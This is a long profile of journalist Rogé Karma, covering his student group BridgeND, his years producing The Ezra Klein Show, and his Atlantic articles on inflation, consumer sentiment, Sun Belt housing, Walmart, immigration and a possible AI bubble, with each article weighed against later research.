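# Rogé Karma: from The Ezra Klein Show to economics writing at The Atlantic

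## Education and work on The Ezra Klein Show

Rogé Karma is a staff writer at The Atlantic, a US magazine, where he covers economics and economic policy and writes "Work in Progress", a newsletter about economics and technology. Before that, he was senior editor of *The Ezra Klein Show*, an interview podcast at The New York Times, according to *Rogé Karma*, a short biography from Bloomberg CityLab. He worked on the podcast for a little over four years, first at the news website Vox and then at the Times. He came to it from student organizing at the University of Notre Dame.

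Ezra Klein became known as a political blogger in the mid-2000s, then wrote for The American Prospect and The Washington Post. In 2014 he co-founded Vox, where he hosted *The Ezra Klein Show*. He published *Why We're Polarized* in 2020, and in January 2021 he left Vox for the Times to write a column and relaunch the show. When The New Yorker published *Ezra Klein's Big-Tent Vision of the Democratic Party* in 2025, he was forty-one and had co-written a best-seller, *Abundance*.

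### BridgeND and BridgeUSA

Karma was a freshman at Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana, in the spring of 2015, and he graduated in 2018. For most of that time he helped lead BridgeND, a student group that hosts political discussion across party lines. The fullest account of the group is Michael Bradley's *Notre Dame Student Group Makes National Headlines, Wins National Award* (2018), published in the Irish Rover, a student paper devoted to "upholding the Catholic character" of the university. Bradley gives Karma's graduation year but not what he studied.

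The group grew out of a dispute from the school year before Karma's first. In April 2014 the College Republicans brought the conservative pundit Ann Coulter to speak on campus. Students protested, the official student newspaper, the Observer, ran heated exchanges, professors discussed the subject in class, and the university's president wrote to the whole campus about it. A few students concluded that the real problem was how people at Notre Dame argued. One of them, Patrick Kearney, later told Bradley that the level of rhetoric on campus was "itself debased". They founded the College Moderates, soon renamed it BridgeND, and offered it as a place where political opposites could find compromises. The group held "negotiations" in which participants studied student loan reform over several sessions and produced a policy proposal that both sides had helped write.

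Attendance dwindled. In the spring of 2015 Karma ran for president of the group on a plan to scrap the policy proposals. A group that drafts compromises needs its members to converge, and it tends to attract people who are already moderate. Karma wanted committed members from the left and the right who would state their views and let others attack them. Members were to challenge each other and work at becoming better arguers and listeners. That fall Phillip Muñoz, a professor who directed the university's Tocqueville Program, let Karma and a fellow officer, Mimi Teixeira, run one session of his Civil Liberties class like a Bridge meeting. Bradley dates the group's later form to that semester.

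BridgeND brought the idea to a wider public through two kinds of event. For a "Melting Pot", it invited the leaders of many campus organizations, with differing opinions, to discuss one contentious issue in front of other students. The first, on immigration, drew nearly 250 people, and a later one on income inequality was just as popular. "Political Speed Dating" was a smaller event in which participants moved around a room and exchanged views briefly with each partner. The Christian Science Monitor put the October 2017 session on its front cover. More than 150 new students signed up at one activities night at the start of the year, and the mailing list passed 500. These figures measure turnout, and Bradley doesn't report whether anyone left a Melting Pot thinking differently.

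Some of the article's larger claims come from Karma himself. He told Bradley that BridgeND had become the first student organization with its own column in the Observer, which the group soon used to attack the student government's Diversity Council for expelling a member over an op-ed. He argued that people with a legal right to free speech also have a responsibility to use it well, and described the project as "just as much about rebranding free speech as it is about promoting it". He said the group did not protest against administrators or demand new campus policies because he expected students to improve campus culture from the bottom up. Bradley describes the 2015 overhaul without attributing the account to anyone, but everyone he quotes had founded or led the group, and he includes no critics of it. His friendly account is probably reliable on dates and formats, but less so on how much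 the group mattered.

BridgeND began to spread to other universities when friends of one of its co-founders asked to start a chapter at the University of California, Berkeley, at a time of riots there over controversial speakers. Students at Colorado-Boulder and Arizona State were also interested, and the leaders of these chapters set up BridgeUSA, a national umbrella organization. By July 2018 it was helping about a dozen chapters get started, and Karma was its director of chapter development, in charge of four consultants who advised new groups. He described the arrangement as "a purely Federalist model", in which each chapter adapted the basic format to its own campus. The national body supplied money, mentors, training in organizing and a network of other chapters, but set no national agenda. In New York in June 2018, Karma was among the representatives who collected an award for outstanding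 student group from Heterodox Academy, an association of academics that promotes viewpoint diversity in universities. It is unclear how long he stayed with BridgeUSA after graduating.

### From Vox to The New York Times

Karma joined *The Ezra Klein Show* in July 2019, when Vox still produced it. The date comes from a biographical note that the Times published in November 2021, when he first guest-hosted. The note describes his stories and interviews at Vox as "ranging from policing and racial justice to democracy reform and the coronavirus". It does not mention economics, but a one-line summary of a year and a half of work may omit many subjects.

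*We train police to be warriors*, an article from the summer of 2020, closely fits the description and is probably Karma's. It opens with Presidents Richard Nixon, Bill Clinton and Donald Trump each praising police officers as people who risk their lives to fight crime. The writer then calls this picture largely misleading. The "fatal mismatch" of the subtitle is between training that prepares officers for combat and a job that largely resembles social work.

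One of the article's sources was Arthur Rizer, a former police officer and 21-year Army veteran who ran the criminal justice program at the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank. In the excerpts that the institute posted as *We train police to be warriors*, Rizer argued that officers know how to use force but lack the tools for everything else. He also blamed recruitment, saying that police work attracts people who want action, and that those who don't want it either never get in or face ridicule from colleagues. These claims are fairly sweeping. If the article is Karma's, his choice of source recalls BridgeND, since a conservative ex-policeman is making a case that many readers in 2020 would have expected from the left.

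Karma moved to The New York Times with the show. The earliest episode notes for the Times' version of *The Ezra Klein Show*, for a two-minute trailer dated January 13, 2021, credit him and Jeff Geld as producers. They were the only credited producers for the first couple of months. Annie Galvin had joined them by May, and the team had grown to five by the end of 2022.

It is less clear when Karma became senior editor than when he joined the show. In November 2021, the Times called him the show's staff editor. "Senior editor" first appears beside his name on July 25, 2023, and the July 11 credits listed no senior editor. He may have been promoted that month, or he may have held the title for some time before it appeared in the credits.

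According to the 2021 note, Karma's job covered "everything related to the show, from editing to interview prep to guest selection". On an interview podcast, most of the work besides hosting happens before and after the recording. A producer looks for guests, reads their books and papers, and prepares the host with background and possible questions. After the recording, the producer helps cut a long conversation into a shorter, coherent one. A senior editor does less of this for any single episode and more across all of them, deciding which guests to invite, which angle to take, and whether a cut works. At the Times, other people checked facts, mixed the sound and wrote the music.

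That is a lot of influence over what a program covers, but the show remained Klein's. He told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had his name in the title because what held it together was what he was "actually thinking about and interested in".

### The AI episodes

Karma's credits on artificial intelligence go back to 2021. In June of that year, Klein interviewed Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, and told listeners that understanding the debate over AI better was one of his projects for the year. The Times credits Galvin, Geld and Karma as producers of the episode. Economists first used the phrase "alignment problem" for systems and incentives that fail to match the goals of the people who set them up. Applied to AI, it is the worry that people will build a machine to help them and be harmed by it, partly because they did not understand what they had asked it to do. Much of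 the conversation was about more immediate questions, such as how developers planned to make money and how a government might regulate algorithms that nobody fully understands. Klein and Christian also discussed the idea that automation threatens people's dignity more than their jobs.

Klein also interviewed OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and science fiction writer Ted Chiang that year. Karma very likely worked on both episodes, since the team was so small, but his credit is confirmed only for the interview with Christian.

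Karma was still on the show when it returned to AI in March 2023, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. He is credited on an interview with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who covers advanced AI, about whether regulators could keep up. He is also credited on *My View on A.I.*, a sixteen-minute solo commentary in which Klein said he had come to believe that change would soon accelerate to a rate "far faster than is safe for society". The Times listed the whole production team under each episode, so the credits show that Karma had contact with the subject but not that he held an opinion about it.

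In April 2023, the Times began to specify in the credits who had produced each episode. Karma is the only named producer of the July 11, 2023 interview with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The interview was mainly about AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and had identified about 200 million of them by 2022. Klein wanted to know what AI development might look like if companies built systems for specific scientific problems instead of chatbots that imitate people. Karma can be tied more closely to this episode than to any other on AI, but Klein asks the questions on the recording. The evidence for Karma's own opinions about AI is what he later published under his byline.

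### In the host's chair

Karma guest-hosted at least twice while Klein was on leave, both times on economic subjects. On November 19, 2021, he interviewed Sarah Jaffe, a labor reporter who wrote *Work Won't Love You Back*. Americans were then quitting their jobs in record numbers, and Karma began by asking why so many of them were rethinking work. Jaffe answered that the ideal of work as a calling is a con that hides a power struggle over people's time and labor. They then discussed corporate virtue signaling, whether the decline of religion helps explain why people revere their careers, and whether "burnout" is too weak a word for what is wrong with modern work.

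The other guest was Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times. The New York Times' *The Ezra Klein Show* (2023) dates the episode to August 1, 2023, which makes it the first of Klein's three-month book leave. It runs almost an hour and a half. The premise was that recent shocks (the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, inflation) had drawn attention away from three slower changes that might matter more: China's rise, the breakup of trading relationships, and a warming climate. Governments, in this view, were now responding to all three with ambitious economic policy.

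According to the summary on Ezra's Bookshelf, a site that collects the show's book recommendations, Wolf doubted that President Biden's industrial policy, the use of public money to build up chosen industries at home, would succeed. He and Karma discussed why globalization had continued despite so many predictions of its end, and a dispute among Democrats over whether to bring production back to the United States ("onshoring") or move it to friendly countries ("friendshoring"). They also discussed whether China's latest troubles were the start of a deeper decline, and the American economy, which had held up far better than most economists expected, making a recession look much less likely than it had six months earlier.

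The notes to The Ezra Klein Show's *How Martin Wolf Understands This Global Economic Moment* give some idea of how Karma prepared. They link to a speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, to modeling of what Biden's climate and infrastructure laws would achieve, and to two contrasting academic papers. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson's "The China Shock" is about the lasting damage that Chinese imports did to workers in some parts of the United States, while Pinelopi Goldberg and Tristan Reed question whether the world economy is deglobalizing. Wolf recommended three books on long-run growth and power, including *Power and Progress*, in which Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology does not automatically enrich ordinary workers. Wolf expressed the skepticism about industrial policy, and the summary does not give Karma's position.

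Karma's last credit as senior editor is on the September 5, 2023, episode. A week later, Annie-Rose Strasser, the executive producer of the Times's opinion podcasts, had taken over the post, and Karma was no longer listed on the production team. His next job was at The Atlantic.

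## Economics at The Atlantic: inflation, housing, labor and the public mood

Karma's earliest known article for The Atlantic came out on October 20, 2023, just over six weeks after his last credit as senior editor of Klein's podcast. He may have joined the staff somewhat earlier. Bunk, a history website that collects articles from other publications, lists the October article and two more from his first year at the magazine.

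Derek Thompson, who co-wrote *Abundance* with Klein, wrote the newsletter "Work in Progress" before Karma. Thompson was still writing it in June 2025, when Roush (2025) reported in *Thompson departing The Atlantic* that he was leaving the magazine after 17 years. The exact date Karma took over is unclear. Karma has since written about AI investment and the job prospects of young graduates, but he began with inflation, pay, housing and the public mood.

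In *The Truth About Immigration and the American Worker with Rogé Karma*, a Pitchfork Economics podcast interview recorded in June 2025, a host asked Karma why he does this work. He complained that journalists write about economics for insiders, in jargon, as if the stock market mattered most. He wants to explain the economy, a "mysterious, often opaque, but deeply important machine", to the people it affects.

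Karma usually starts from a belief that sounds like common sense, or that most economists hold, and looks for numbers that don't fit it. He then goes through the possible explanations and often keeps more than one. The subtitle of *Why America Abandoned the Greatest Economy in History*, from November 2023, is a joke about this habit, with "Yes" as the answer to whether race, class or something else drove the country's turn to free markets.

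### Lowering inflation without a recession

*The 1970s Economic Theory That Needs to Die*, published in October 2023, disputes the theory that a country can bring high inflation down only by putting people out of work. Economists usually express this theory with the Phillips curve, a graph on which inflation rises as unemployment falls. In this theory, when workers are scarce, employers bid up wages and then raise prices to cover them, so a central bank that wants lower inflation has to raise interest rates until people spend less and firms cut jobs. Americans remembered that Paul Volcker, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 1979, broke that decade's inflation with very high interest rates that also caused a recession.

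Prominent economists still held this view in 2023. The Cato Institute's *Wasn't Lower Inflation Supposed to Be Impossible Without Higher Unemployment?* quotes a paper in which Frederic Mishkin, a former Fed governor, and four co-authors found "no post-1950 precedent" for a central bank sharply reducing inflation without a recession or substantial job losses. The United States then came very close to doing so. Inflation peaked at 9 percent in June 2022 and fell nearly to its pre-pandemic level over the next 18 months, while unemployment reached historic lows. Karma concluded that the Fed could tame inflation without triggering a recession, and asked whether its officials would accept the good news.

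He was right about that, but whether the theory needs to die depends on why inflation fell. The American Prospect (2024) favored a supply explanation. The researcher Mike Konczal had examined 123 categories of goods and services, excluding food and energy. If weak demand had lowered prices, people would also have been buying less. Instead, in 73 percent of the goods and 66 percent of the services, prices fell while supply grew. That suggests that factories and shippers had recovered from the disruptions caused by the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and that the Fed had less to do with the fall in inflation.

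The economists Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson offer the best defense of the old theory in *It's Baaack*. They keep the Phillips curve but let its slope vary with the tightness of the labor market, which they measure by the number of job vacancies per unemployed worker. When vacancies far outnumber job seekers, the curve is steep, and a slight cooling of demand lowers inflation a lot. Employers can withdraw job advertisements before they have to fire anyone. Benigno and Eggertsson agree with Karma that the Fed could avoid a significant recession, but in their model this was possible because labor was exceptionally scarce. Once that scarcity ends, lowering inflation further leads to job losses again.

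The events of 2023 disproved the rule that disinflation always requires a recession, but did not settle whether inflation and unemployment are linked. Karma's *The Federal Reserve's Little Secret*, from June 2024, was more cautious. According to its subtitle, no one really knows how interest rates work, including the officials who set them.

### Why people thought the economy was bad

People had reason to be pleased when inflation fell without a recession, but at first they weren't. In 2022, the economics commentator Kyla Scanlon coined "vibecession" for a period in which people say the economy is bad while standard measures such as growth and employment look good. Karma wrote about this mismatch in February 2024 in *What Would It Take to Convince Americans That the Economy Is Fine?*, which ran in the April print issue as *The Grumpy Economy*.

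He begins by asking readers to guess the worst moment for the American economy in the past half century. By the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, it was June 2022, rather than a more obvious candidate such as the late 1970s, the 2008 crash or the arrival of COVID. Inflation was at its peak then, so some pessimism made sense. But the public remained gloomy over the next 18 months, even as output, jobs and wages all improved.

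His first explanation is that economists and shoppers mean different things by inflation. Official indexes weight each item by how much households spend on it, so housing counts for about a third and supermarket food for less than a tenth, but people notice the prices of things they buy often. Food prices rose about 6 percent during 2023, twice the pace of the previous two decades. In a poll that The Atlantic commissioned, 60 percent of respondents put grocery prices among the three things they considered most when judging the economy. Similarly, Paul Donovan of UBS told Karma that Italian consumers in 2002 believed prices were rising by nearly 20 percent a year. The true rate was 2 percent, but the price of an espresso had jumped after the switch to the euro.

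People also care more about how high prices are than how fast they rise. By early 2024 groceries cost 25 percent more than before the pandemic, and lower inflation did not reverse that increase. Karma expected people to get used to the higher prices. Ryan Cummings and Neale Mahoney, two Stanford economists who had advised the Biden administration, estimated that lower inflation takes 18 to 24 months to show up fully in consumer sentiment. They posted their analysis in December 2023, 18 months after inflation peaked. Sentiment made its largest two-month gain in more than 30 years that month and the next. The timing fits their estimate well, but it is only one case, and Karma points out that food inflation had also just dropped below 3 percent.

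The other explanation is political. Cummings and Mahoney found that when the other party holds the presidency, Republicans' view of the economy worsens more than twice as much as Democrats' does. Karma adds that many young progressives have come to believe the economy is rigged. In a CNN poll, 63 percent of Democrats aged 45 and over thought the economy was improving, compared with 35 percent of younger Democrats. Karma also suspects that the press contributed, since newspaper coverage had become gloomier than the economic data would predict.

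He attributes the gloom partly to prices and partly to politics, and he thought only the gloom about prices was likely to fade. He expected a buoyant mood by the fall of 2024 if only prices and jobs mattered and no new crisis came. A later article, *The 'Vibecession' Is Over. The 'Permacession' Is Here*, reports that the Michigan index had fallen to its lowest point since the survey began in 1952. By then, 5 percent of potential Democratic voters rated the economy excellent or good, compared with 43 percent of potential Republican voters. Either people had not got used to the higher prices or they had found new reasons to worry.

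The public was arguably never very wrong about the economy. Karma writes that inflation-adjusted wages had recently passed their pre-pandemic level. Brookings' *The paradox between the macroeconomy and household sentiment* puts the gain in median weekly earnings since late 2019 at 0.3 percent, almost nothing for more than four years. Household wealth grew by $28 trillion after inflation, but the gains came through houses and shares, so a renter with no investments had little reason to feel better off. Karma gave this less weight than it deserved, and he was even more exuberant in a later essay, *The U.S. Economy Reaches Superstar Status*, which compared the economy to LeBron James and Taylor Swift at their peaks. Outside the Beltway's *The Economy is Better Than it Feels* called that essay's original title, which included "Absolutely Fantastic", hyperbolic.

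Economists still disagree about the public's complaints. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Council of Economic Advisers Chair Questions Nature of Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports on an October lecture by Cecilia Rouse, the president of the Brookings Institution. She saw little sign of a widespread crisis in working hours, medical care or debt, but said falling homeownership and savings were clearer signs of strain. She also pointed to the growing share of adults under 35 who live at home.

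### Housing in the Sun Belt

*The Whole Country Is Starting to Look Like California*, published on June 30, 2025, is about rising home prices in the Sun Belt, the fast-growing South and Southwest. People had moved there to escape high prices, which most people who follow the subject associate with coastal, Democratic cities that make building difficult. Karma wrote that over the previous decade the median home price had risen 134 percent in Phoenix, 133 percent in Miami and 129 percent in Atlanta, against about 75 percent in New York and San Francisco, though the increases in Dallas and Los Angeles were similar, at 99 and 97 percent.

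Karma relied on the economists Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko. In *America's housing supply problem* (2025), they use census data from 1950 to 2023 to track construction and prices, and examine six metropolitan areas closely. Phoenix once added homes several times as fast as Los Angeles, but by the 2010s the difference had nearly vanished.

| Average yearly growth in the number of homes | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2010s |
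|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 9.1% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Los Angeles | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Glaeser and Gyourko conclude that higher interest rates and construction costs explain only part of the rise in prices. Karma attributes the slowdown in building to zoning that was strict all along but had little effect while Sun Belt cities could spread outward. A developer on empty land at the edge of town has no neighbors to object. But Miami has run into the Everglades and Phoenix into tribal lands, while the edges of Atlanta and Dallas are about as far out as people will commute. To keep growing, these cities have to build more densely in places where people already live, and the zoning code matters there. Alex Armlovich, a housing analyst at the Niskanen Center, told Karma that Atlanta's zoning code was "almost identical to L.A. in the 1990s".

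Karma supports this with a 2018 survey of 44 metropolitan areas, which Gyourko co-wrote. Miami and Phoenix were among the ten with the most restrictive rules, ahead of Boston. Karma adds that Dallas and Nashville were in the top 25, which is much weaker evidence, since a city ranked 25th of 44 would be less restrictive than most.

Glaeser and Gyourko also suggest that growing cities attract affluent, educated people who have the time and money to fight new housing, as Karma explains in a passage quoted in the blog post *To Put Down Roots and Then Oppose New Development* (2025). Building slowed most where the share of graduates rose, and within cities it slowed most in well-off, low-density suburbs. Karma calls this explanation a hypothesis. The causation could also run the other way, because when a city stops building and prices rise, only affluent people can afford to move in.

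His account of the study is accurate, though it may make the story sound more uniform than it is. Brookings' *What is driving up housing costs across the US?* (2025) notes that the causes of the slowdown differ between metropolitan areas and include construction costs. Raven Molloy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, also pointed out in her comments on the paper that people can rent, and that rents need not rise as fast as house prices. Glaeser and Gyourko concede this in a footnote. A doubling of house prices in Phoenix is therefore a poor measure of what it costs to live there.

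The market had also turned before Karma published. Lichtenberg (2026), in *America's housing market decline is 'no longer just a Sun Belt story'*, wrote in May 2026 that Sun Belt cities had led a two-year fall in prices, after a pandemic land rush pushed values in Austin, Tampa and Phoenix to unsustainable levels. Tully (2026), in *The 'affordability economy' has created a housing market nobody predicted*, described prices collapsing in the Sun Belt and soaring in the Rust Belt. Karma's ten-year comparison included the rush and hid the start of the fall. The long decline in building is real and began well before the pandemic, but some of the price increase that he attributed to zoning probably came from a temporary surge in demand.

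### Large employers and immigration

Karma's articles on pay are about who gains and loses at work. *A Baffling Academic Feud Over Income Inequality*, from February 2024, drew on research by David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew into the unusually fast wage growth of low-paid workers after the pandemic. That December he wrote *The Walmart Effect*, about a company known for low pay and low prices.

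In 2005 Jason Furman, later chair of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, called Walmart "a progressive success story". He argued that although its workers earned little, poor families saved far more at the checkout than they could have lost in wages. Karma cites two newer studies that challenge this view. Lukas Lehner, Zachary Parolin and two colleagues used a survey that has followed more than 18,000 Americans since 1968. They compared people who had a Walmart Supercenter, a very large store that also sells groceries, open near them with similar people who did not. Over ten years, household income near the new stores fell 6 percent relative to the others, or about $5,000 a year. An estimate Walmart commissioned puts families' savings at $3,100.

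Karma then notes that the first study could blame Walmart for a decline that was coming anyway, since the company may choose places already heading for trouble. In the second study, Justin Wiltshire addressed this by comparing counties where Walmart opened with counties where local opposition stopped it from opening. Earnings still fell by more than shoppers saved, and after five years total employment was about 3 percent lower. Much of the loss was outside retail. Karma explains that when Walmart drives out local grocers, the farms, bakeries and factories that supplied them lose their customers. As the main employer left in town, Walmart then has monopsony power, meaning that it can pay less because workers have few other places to go.

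Lehner and his colleagues have since revised their figures. INET Oxford, an economics institute at the University of Oxford, now puts the fall in household income at about 4 percent. At the income Karma's numbers imply, that is roughly $3,300 a year, barely more than the $3,100 in savings. Karma's claim that the lost income would far exceed the savings, even on Walmart's generous estimate, no longer holds. Many economists think the true savings are smaller, so he may still be right that families end up poorer. *Power and poverty* (Lehner, Parolin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that poverty rises by 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points after a Supercenter opens, with younger and less-educated adults most affected.

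The consultancy Analysis Group defends the company, arguing that its stores reduce food insecurity and pay at least as well as other retailers. Karma compares it with Target, Costco and regional grocers, which pay more, so both claims about wages could be true. When he asked Furman about the new research, Furman said he wasn't sure what to make of it and referred him to labor economists.

In *The Truth About Immigration and the American Worker* (2025), Karma disputes the belief that immigrants lower the pay of native-born workers. He explained the argument on Pitchfork Economics. In 1980, about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for Florida, and Miami's workforce grew by about 8 percent almost immediately. The economist David Card compared wages there with wages in similar cities and found virtually no effect on native-born workers. Immigrants compete for jobs, but they also buy food,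 housing and health care, which creates jobs. If immigrants take work as fry cooks, more restaurants can open, which need waiters, hosts and managers who speak fluent English.

Deportation seems to have the opposite effect. Between 2008 and 2014, the federal program Secure Communities deported about half a million people. It reached different places at different times, so economists could compare them. For every 100 immigrant workers deported, Karma said, native-born workers lost nine jobs. Another study of the program found that home prices rose by about $50,000 where deportations were higher, because builders had lost part of their workforce.

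He acknowledges that wages may dip for two or three years while an economy adjusts, and that particular trades can suffer. When many Puerto Ricans moved to Orlando after Hurricane Maria, construction pay fell there, but higher pay in restaurants and hotels more than made up for it.

The main challenge comes from George Borjas, an economist at Harvard. At least 60 percent of the Mariel arrivals had not finished high school, so Borjas looked only at Miami workers who hadn't either, and found that their wages dropped by 10 to 30 percent. Card had grouped these workers with high school graduates, as the Center for Global Development explains, which could have hidden a loss among the dropouts. In *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, Clemens and Hunt (2017) attributed the drop to a sharp rise in 1980 in the share of Black men in the Miami survey sample. Because these men earned less on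 average, the average wage would have fallen even if nobody's pay had changed. Borjas disputes this. Card's result looks stronger, especially as Karma can point to similar findings from Israel, France and Denmark, but it is more contested than Karma made it sound. He told the hosts that follow-up research had found no harm to high school dropouts, and didn't mention Borjas.

Karma doubts that most opponents of immigration are motivated by wages. In Gallup's polling, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 28 percent in 2020 to 55 percent in 2024, and he attributed much of the rise to a sense that the border was out of control. He proposed a larger, more orderly legal immigration system and more housing, so that people would have less reason to see newcomers as rivals for homes. Both hosts already agreed with him, and neither pressed him on the evidence.

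## The 2025 article on a possible AI bubble

In *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?*, published in The Atlantic on September 7, 2025, Karma examines the belief behind the AI boom, that the technology will make workers dramatically more productive. He finds little evidence that it has begun to do so, so he asks whether the United States is in an AI bubble, meaning that investment and share prices have run ahead of the profits AI can deliver in the near term.

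Karma presents the bubble as a possibility. He writes that AI may still become as transformative as its boosters claim, but "eventually could turn out to be a long time". He discloses that The Atlantic entered a corporate partnership with OpenAI in 2024. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation supported the project, according to a closing note.

### Developers who were slower with AI

Karma opens with a randomized trial by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on these projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real bugs and feature requests to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without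 AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished tasks. AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code. Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before randomly assigning each one to be done with or without AI, then compared how long they took.

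The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterward believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent saving and machine-learning researchers 38 percent. Nate Rush, one of the paper's lead authors, told Karma that the team hadn't really considered the possibility of a slowdown.

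Karma rounds the slowdown to 20 percent and gives no margin of error. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent, so the trial is decent evidence that AI slowed these people down but gives only a rough idea of how much. He adds that no single experiment is the final word, that coding tools had since become more reliable, and that less experienced workers might gain more. But he thinks the trial could equally make AI look more useful than it is, because most office work is harder to automate than programming, which has huge amounts of training data and clear definitions of success.

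METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

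Both later intervals include zero, and METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. One finished none of the tasks that were assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. AI likely saves the most time on the missing tasks, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates.

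The slowdown described at the start of Karma's article was probably real, but it had probably disappeared within a year. The developers also misjudged their own speed, which matters more for the rest of his argument, and nothing in the second study contradicts that finding. METR is still cautious about programmers' reports of very large gains.

### Capability and reliability

Karma attributes the slowdown to the "capability-reliability gap", the difference between what an AI system can do some of the time and what it can do consistently enough for real work. Even the best systems made small mistakes or slightly misunderstood instructions, so developers had to check everything. He writes that checking and redoing the code often took longer than writing it themselves would have.

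This is only part of the explanation. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes, including unreliable AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, which fits Karma's account, but they spent only about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The other causes were that the developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their code extremely well, the projects were very large and complex, and the work depended on knowledge nobody had written down. Someone building a small new program has few of these problems. Karma mentions that the developers were experts but says nothing about the projects, so he makes the result sound more general than it is.

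His other evidence for the gap comes from METR's time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then had AI models attempt them. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the best models had reached nearly an hour. Karma objects that a system succeeding only half the time is "essentially useless on its own".

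That is too harsh, because the 50 percent rate applies to tasks as long as the horizon, and models do better on shorter ones. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), if models complete a task half the time now, they will complete it 80 percent of the time in about 14 months, after two doublings of the time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is therefore roughly a quarter as long as the 50 percent one. A model that completes hour-long tasks half the time should complete 15-minute tasks about 80 percent of the time.

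Even a 50 percent success rate can save time if mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, and checking the AI's attempt takes ten minutes. Half the time the attempt is good, and the job takes only those ten minutes. Otherwise the person does it by hand, for a total of 70 minutes. The average is 40 minutes, a saving of a third. If checking takes half an hour, the saving disappears, and checking may take longer than that when errors are hard to see. Karma's "on its own" is a fair qualification, since few people would let such a system do important work unsupervised, but a worker who could check its output quickly could still have saved time.

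Karma also doubted that AI would keep improving as fast as it had. New models had been delayed. OpenAI had released GPT-5 the month before, and he judged it a modest improvement at best by most rigorous measures, though a major step up in coding. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, more than three-quarters thought current approaches were unlikely to produce a system that matches human intelligence.

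Progress sped up instead. Kwa and colleagues had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. METR's chart later showed them doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were still improving fast but had become harder to measure.

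The trend is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

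The gap between capability and reliability has also persisted, although the examples Karma used are out of date. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's measurements of work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Karma underestimated how fast AI would improve, but he was right that scores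 on well-defined tasks are a poor guide to how AI performs in an ordinary job.

### Weak returns and the J-curve

Karma suggests that unreliability also explains why businesses were getting so little from AI. He writes that MIT researchers tracked 300 publicly disclosed AI projects and found that 95 percent failed to raise profits. In a report from the consultancy McKinsey, 71 percent of companies said they used generative AI, and more than 80 percent of those saw no "tangible impact" on earnings.

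The 95 percent figure is weaker than it sounds because companies choose which projects to announce, so these 300 may not be typical. Generative AI had also been in wide use for less than three years, and a tool can save employees time long before the effect shows up in a company's profits. The McKinsey figure has the same limitation. The bubble argument is about productivity, which neither figure measures.

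The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gave Karma the main opposing case. He argues that major technologies follow a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity falls at first while businesses struggle to use the new tool, then rises once they have reorganized around it. Electricity became available in the 1880s, but factories gained little until Henry Ford redesigned production in the 1910s. Brynjolfsson thought AI was in the early, falling part of the curve and would "really" take off in the second half of the 2020s.

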